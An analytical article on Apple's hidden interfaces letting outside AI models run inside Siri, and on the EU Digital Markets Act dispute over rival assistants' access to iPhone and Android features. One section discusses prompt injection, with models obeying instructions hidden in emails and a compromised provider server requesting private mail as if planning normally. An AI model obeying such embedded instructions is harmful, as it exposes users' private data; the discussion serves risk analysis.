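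Cult of Mac reports that the App Store's guideline 5.1.2(i) requires apps to get permission before sharing personal data with outside AI services. An AI company that delivered its Siri extension inside an app would presumably have to follow this rule too.

Users can also consult the Apple Intelligence Report, which lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, if they have switched it on in the privacy settings. In a text dated 14 September 2026, Apple says that the report also includes requests to "Apple Intelligence extensions" used with features such as Siri or Image Playground. The plural fits the reported plan for more providers, though Apple may just be using a general term. It is unclear from the text whether a replacement for the server model would count as such an extension. If it didn't, the report might omit requests to that model, where a record matters most.

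In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager said there was no restriction that would let organisations keep Apple Intelligence on the device and block both Private Cloud Compute and outside providers, but that they could manage or turn off individual features. To keep confidential emails from outside models in Siri, a company would therefore need a separate switch for those models.

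### Whether more providers mean more danger

Apple's own model has the same basic problem. Private Cloud Compute protects a request from Apple's staff and from intruders on the server, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in an email. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that the difficulty lies in the chain of permissions and actions that links a model to many apps. That chain stays the same when GPT-5.6 replaces Apple's model. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), part of its dispute with the EU, cites attacks in which researchers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Those attacks are a reason for caution about Siri AI too.

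A replacement might even be safer in this respect, because a stronger model could be better at telling the user's request from an instruction in an email. But benchmark scores don't measure that ability, and Apple can train its own model on attacks against Siri's particular tools. No one has yet tested both models on the same hostile emails, so it isn't clear which is safer.

The argument that more providers add risk is stronger when it concerns trust in the provider itself. With Inference Providing, the provider's server selects which tool calls to make. A criminal who took over that server, or a dishonest company that published an attractive free model, could request private emails without planting any instructions, and the request would look like normal planning. Model Delegation limits this danger because a dishonest chatbot receives only what the user sends it and has to go through Siri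 for anything else.

More providers would also make Apple's testing harder. Apple can repeat its security tests before it changes its own model, but an outside company could update its model without telling Apple, and the new version might be vulnerable to an attack that the old one resisted. The overall risk of prompt injection may barely change for one person who replaces Apple's model with a well-run competitor's. Across all iPhone users, however, attackers could look for the weakest provider with enough customers to be worth the effort. Apple could reduce this risk by granting access only to companies whose models pass regular security tests, but it would then be deciding which of its competitors were safe enough.

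## European law and the dispute over rival assistants

If Apple opened Siri to outside models, it might want to admit only the companies it considered safe, but European Union law restricts its freedom to do so. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Union (2022) adopted to open the largest digital platforms to competitors, limits the grounds on which Apple can reserve an iPhone feature for its own services. Apple and the European Commission, which enforces the law, have been arguing since June about how it applies to Siri AI.

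### What Article 6(7) requires

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. Each designation covers particular products, called core platform services. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS, for example, but its other products fall outside the law unless the Commission lists them too. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent for repeated infringements, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

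Article 6(7) deals with interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's. A gatekeeper must give other providers of services and hardware effective access, free of charge, to the same features of its designated operating system or virtual assistant that its own services and hardware can use. A second sentence gives a similar right to companies whose services are "provided together with, or in support of" the gatekeeper's platform.

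Apple's own service therefore sets the standard for rivals' access. If Siri can search a user's mail on an iPhone, a competing assistant must be able to do the same. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles, rivals should be able to connect "as effectively as the gatekeeper's own services or hardware". The Council of the European Union published that wording with the final text. A connection that took much longer or needed several extra permissions would probably fall short.

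Under the same standard, rivals can claim only what Apple's own services have, so they cannot claim Siri AI features in Europe while Apple keeps Siri AI off iPhones there. They can still ask for whatever the older Siri uses.

### What counts as a threat to integrity

Under the one exception in Article 6(7), a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system, provided that it justifies them. The article does not define integrity, but a recital on a neighbouring rule about installing apps describes it as protection against unauthorised access. Under that recital, the gatekeeper should also show that no less restrictive measure would work.

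The Commission has read the exception narrowly. In March 2025 it told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, quotes the Commission's reasoning in that decision that legislators had considered and rejected cyber security and data protection as justifications and settled on "integrity only". Apple also could not exclude a company merely because Apple did not trust it, since no outsider can verify trust.

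Privacy still matters under Article 8 of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper's measures to comply with the EU's data protection and cyber security laws. Apple could defend a consent screen on that basis. It would have more difficulty arguing that it can reserve mail search for Siri because other companies are less careful with data.

Prompt injection is hard to place in these categories. If a hijacked assistant changed account settings without permission, Apple could plausibly call that a failure of the system's integrity. If the assistant leaked an email the user had let it read, it would not have broken any of the system's access controls, but the harm could be just as serious. The text of the DMA does not settle which category applies when an assistant follows a stranger's instructions.

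### Why European Macs have Siri AI

The European Commission lists the designated operating systems as iOS, Android for mobile devices and Windows for PCs. It added iPadOS in 2024. The list does not include macOS, so Apple can offer Siri AI on a Mac without giving competing assistants the same access.

Apple said on 8 June that it would withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in all 27 EU member states but offer it there on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. The Apple Watch is also affected, because Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU cannot test their apps with the new Siri features on iOS, iPadOS or watchOS.

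The arrangement fits Apple's argument that the danger comes from other companies' access rather than from Siri AI itself. It is also relevant to pdfu's find, because the Claude demonstration ran on a Mac, where Article 6(7) did not require Apple to give Claude access.

### The two accounts of the refusal

According to Apple, regulators wanted it to give any virtual assistant "direct access to users' private data" and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI became available in the EU. Apple objected that an assistant with this access could read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's ongoing control.

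Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could "safely access the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. Apple wrote that the European Commission "said no" and had not agreed to any of its proposals.

The Commission answered on 9 June that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI and that the company had sought an exemption from the law. ABC News reported the dispute under the headline *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

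Apple and the Commission may be describing the same proposal, Apple as a gradual rollout and the Commission as an exemption. For up to 18 months, Siri AI would have had features that its competitors could not fully use. Article 6(7) contains no grace period for a new feature on an operating system that the Commission designated years ago.

The disagreement over who blocked Siri AI is partly about words. In its Q&A, the European Commission explains that Article 6(7) does not prohibit any product and that gatekeepers alone decide what to launch. That reading of the law is correct, but Apple is complaining about the conditions attached to a launch, which can lead a company to decide against it.

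Apple's statement gives little help in judging whether the company could have met the EU's requirements by September. It describes the Trusted System Agent in one sentence and does not explain which data an assistant would receive, who would approve each action or why the work would take 18 months. The Commission would have had good reason to reject the agent if it delayed every request or supported only some of Siri's actions. The refusal would be harder to defend if the agent gave rivals everything Siri has and only checked their requests for signs of an attack.

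### Contacts since June

Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke by video on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported the conversation the next day in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. Siri AI was still blocked on European iPhones at the time.

The public argument continued through the summer. On 18 August, Lefebvre (2026) wrote in *Siri AI en Europe*, on the French site MacGeneration, that Apple had repeatedly blamed the DMA since June, but that the Commission gave a rather different account on its Q&A page.

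Apple softened its wording on 13 October, and a report on 2 November described optimism about Siri AI's prospects in the EU. A change of tone is weak evidence of an agreement, because both sides have an incentive to sound reasonable while they negotiate. A technical description of the Trusted System Agent that other companies could examine would be stronger evidence.

Under Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to specify how to comply, and the Commission has six months from opening proceedings to adopt a decision. Apple's June statement does not mention such a request. The Commission has just used this procedure for AI assistants on Android.

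### What Google has to open on Android

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision specifying how Google must open Android to competing AI services. It had started the proceedings on 27 January and published a draft in April. The decision aims to give these services the same access to Android's features as Google's own services, such as Gemini, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). It is legally binding, but proceedings of this type cannot lead to a fine because they determine how a company must comply, not whether it has broken the law.

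The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes 11 features in four groups:

| Group | Features that Google must open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | A long press on the home button or navigation handle; a wake word that works with the screen off | Calling another assistant while driving |
| Context | Data that apps store centrally on the device; context-aware suggestions; live input and output from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Seeing a flight number from an email when a partner asks for it |
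| Actions | Actions that apps offer to assistants; screen automation; system settings | Ordering a shopping list from a supermarket's app |
| Resources | Google's on-device models; a rival's own on-device models; running in the background | Summarising text on the phone instead of in the cloud |

With screen automation, the assistant operates an app as a person would, in a separate virtual window. It can read a shopping list and then add each item in the supermarket's app while the user does something else. Assistants can also use actions that an app's developer has defined, much as Siri does through App Intents.

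Google is not allowed to reserve any of the 11 features for the phone's default assistant. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), written for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the restriction that this condition addresses. Only the default assistant could use Android's central store of app data, and only one assistant could be the default at a time. Someone who kept Gemini as the default therefore could not give another assistant the same access to their app data.

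Most of the changes must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If it adds new functions to any of the 11 features, it must offer them to rivals at the same time as to its own services.

Google's objections were similar to Apple's. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails in the hardware and risk a security catastrophe.

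The Commission accepted part of that concern. Users must agree before an assistant can access a feature, and for five of the 11 features Google may also require assistants to meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. The five are screen automation, actions offered by apps, system settings, centrally stored app data and context-aware suggestions. Google must publish the final criteria by 1 May 2027. Google and independent bodies will certify assistants, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

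Wolters Kluwer sees this as a retreat. The five features are the ones a competing assistant needs most, and some of the criteria are hard to measure, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. These terms give the gatekeeper back some of the discretion that the Commission denied Apple in 2025. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI assistants riskier than connected devices such as headphones.

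That explanation is convincing, because headphones, unlike an assistant, cannot read a message and then order something. But the criticism that the criteria are vague is also reasonable, because a small company may struggle to prove that its assistant resists attacks when there is no agreed test for them.

### What the decision suggests for the iPhone

The Android decision does not bind Apple, but it interprets the article that applies to Apple, for the same kind of product. The Android features it covers have close parallels in Siri AI. The Spotlight index corresponds roughly to Android's central store of app data, and the App Toolbox to the actions that Android apps offer.

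Apple's description of "nearly unlimited access" looks exaggerated compared with the decision. The Commission allowed Google to require certification for the most sensitive features, and apps can choose which actions and stored data to share. But Apple wrote its statement five weeks before the decision, and the Commission may not have offered Apple the same terms.

Apple has a better case on timing. Google got more than a year for most of the features and more than two years for one, and the Commission's account mentions no requirement to switch off Gemini's functions in the meantime. Apple asked for 18 months. The Commission can reply that Gemini's features were already on the market while Siri AI was new, and that Google too must share new functions immediately. That difference is legally real, but it means a company that brings an assistant to Europe late faces a stricter timetable than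 one whose assistant is already there.

Certification would protect users by determining whether an assistant may use a feature at all, while the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary, could examine each request as it comes. Apple could combine the two. The European Commission left the exact technical design to Google, so an intermediary does not seem excluded in principle, but Apple would still have to show that rivals using it got results as good as Siri's.

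Scott Morton, writing before the final Android decision, is much less sympathetic to Apple. In her view, Apple cannot escape Article 6(7) by running Siri on another company's model, because Apple still controls iOS and decides how the parts fit together. She also considers the privacy argument effectively refuted, because users ask for an assistant that can read their emails, Apple has already let Google offer AI services to iPhone owners, and Apple could set standards for everyone else.

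Her first point about Apple's control of iOS is sound. Her comparison with Google is weaker. Apple's privacy requirements cover the models that Google helped build, but an independent assistant would normally send the user's data to its own company's servers. Setting standards for other companies is the more promising answer to Apple, and the Commission later did this with Android.

Scott Morton also wants a separate investigation of Apple's agreement with Google, which she fears could close the iPhone to other AI companies just as Google reserves Android for Gemini. She concedes that outsiders know too little about the contract to judge its effects. The interfaces that pdfu found are modest evidence against the iPhone being closed completely, though Apple has not yet opened them to anyone.

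### Would the hidden interfaces satisfy the law?

The comparison that follows is analysis, not a legal finding. It takes the four groups from the Android decision and applies them to what pdfu demonstrated:

| What a rival assistant needs | Model Delegation | Inference Providing |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | The user opens Siri, then picks or names the chatbot | The user calls Siri |
| Context | The request, plus anything the user attaches or Siri adds | Results from Siri's searches |
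| Actions | Siri acts after the chatbot hands back the task | Siri's tools, through tool calls |
| Resources on the device | None shown | None shown, since it replaces the server model |
| The provider's own interface | Its name and answers appear inside Siri | Siri's screen and voice |

In the invented request about Maria's dinner, a user of Model Delegation would ask Siri to ask Claude to text Maria that they will arrive at the time in her email. Claude would receive that sentence but not the email, unless Siri found it and passed it on. Siri AI can do the whole job itself, so Claude would be at a clear disadvantage.

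With Inference Providing, the outside model would have Siri's tools, so it could use nearly the same context and take nearly the same actions as Siri. But it would be operating as Siri, so Anthropic could not give the assistant its own wake word, design its screens or decide when it offers help unprompted.

Article 6(7) is meant to let competitors offer their own services. Running inside Siri is a poor substitute for an AI company that wants to sell its own assistant, particularly if Apple can change the planner prompt or the tools at any time. Neither interface as demonstrated would therefore be likely to satisfy the article alone, and even if Apple offered both, the rival would still have no direct way to be called.

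If Apple gave the Model Delegation entitlement only to the large companies it has reportedly approached, a smaller competitor would have a strong complaint. The Android decision suggests that a process with published criteria, independent certifiers and a deadline for answering each request would be acceptable. Apple could not charge for the access.

An expanded version of Model Delegation could come much closer. The user could start a conversation with Claude's own wake word, and Claude could then ask the system to search the user's mail, receive the results, and request an action. Apple could check each request without planning the task itself. That would resemble the little Apple has published about its Trusted System Agent proposal, though nothing public connects that proposal with either of the interfaces pdfu found.

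### The claim that the law requires a choice of models

The DMA's main obligations, in Articles 5 to 7, cover such things as apps, default settings, virtual assistants and access to features. None of them gives users a right to choose the AI model inside an assistant. TechSpot linked pdfu's find to the DMA as a law that mandates a choice of models, but the text does not support that description.

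Article 6(3) comes closest to requiring Apple to let users choose which model runs Siri. Users must be able to change default settings that steer them towards the gatekeeper's own products. For some products, the gatekeeper must also show a list of competitors when the user first opens them. Virtual assistants can fall under this rule, but only if the Commission has designated them. The Commission's original designation of Apple in September 2023 covered the App Store, Safari and iOS, not Siri. Even if it designated Siri, users would get a choice between assistants rather than between models that could run Siri.

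heise's *Apple AI*, a May report on the planned Extensions menu, states more cautiously that the DMA could be used to enforce the replacement of Siri with other assistants. This is much closer to the law, although Article 6(7) on its own would give the other assistant equal access and leave Siri in place.

A lawyer could still argue for TechSpot's version from the second sentence of Article 6(7). Apple's server model could count as a service "in support of" iOS, and OpenAI could then demand the same connection to Siri's tools for its own model. Scott Morton similarly writes that if a Gemini model has access to the iPhone's features through Siri, competing models need that access too. Apple would answer that nobody buys or uses the server model separately from Siri, that it is a component of Siri, and that competitors can connect their models to those features through their own assistants.

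The Android decision supports Apple's side. The decision's rules on models cover only those on the device. Rivals may use Google's on-device models and install their own, but Google does not have to let anyone replace the model behind Gemini. It presumably would have to if Article 6(7) guaranteed a choice of models. If Apple ever lets users run Siri on GPT-5.6, that will probably be Apple's own commercial decision.

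### Whether Apple could limit the choice to Europe

Apple has previously limited concessions to the places where they are required. For example, the DMA requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, and Apple did not extend that change to the United States. If Apple opened Siri only because of European pressure, it could likewise limit the change to the EU by checking the region of the device or the user's account.

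The known details of the interfaces suggest that they are not meant for Europe alone. They are also present in macOS, which the DMA does not cover in this respect. Bloomberg's reports described the Extensions menu as a general feature of iOS 27 and a possible source of subscription income, which would make little sense if it were planned only for Europe. The existing ChatGPT link is not a European concession either, and Model Delegation appears to extend it.

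An option limited to the EU also faces a practical obstacle, because both interfaces work inside Siri AI, which European iPhones do not have. The option would at first reach only Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU, devices on which the law does not require it. In the near term, Apple is more likely to offer Claude inside Siri in the United States while European iPhone owners wait for Siri AI itself.

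Apple could more plausibly split the feature later, by offering Model Delegation everywhere and adding broader rights in the EU, such as a separate wake word or direct access to the search index. Scott Morton expects that countries such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and Brazil may want to follow the EU's rules for AI assistants. The more countries do so, the less Apple would gain from maintaining a separate European version.
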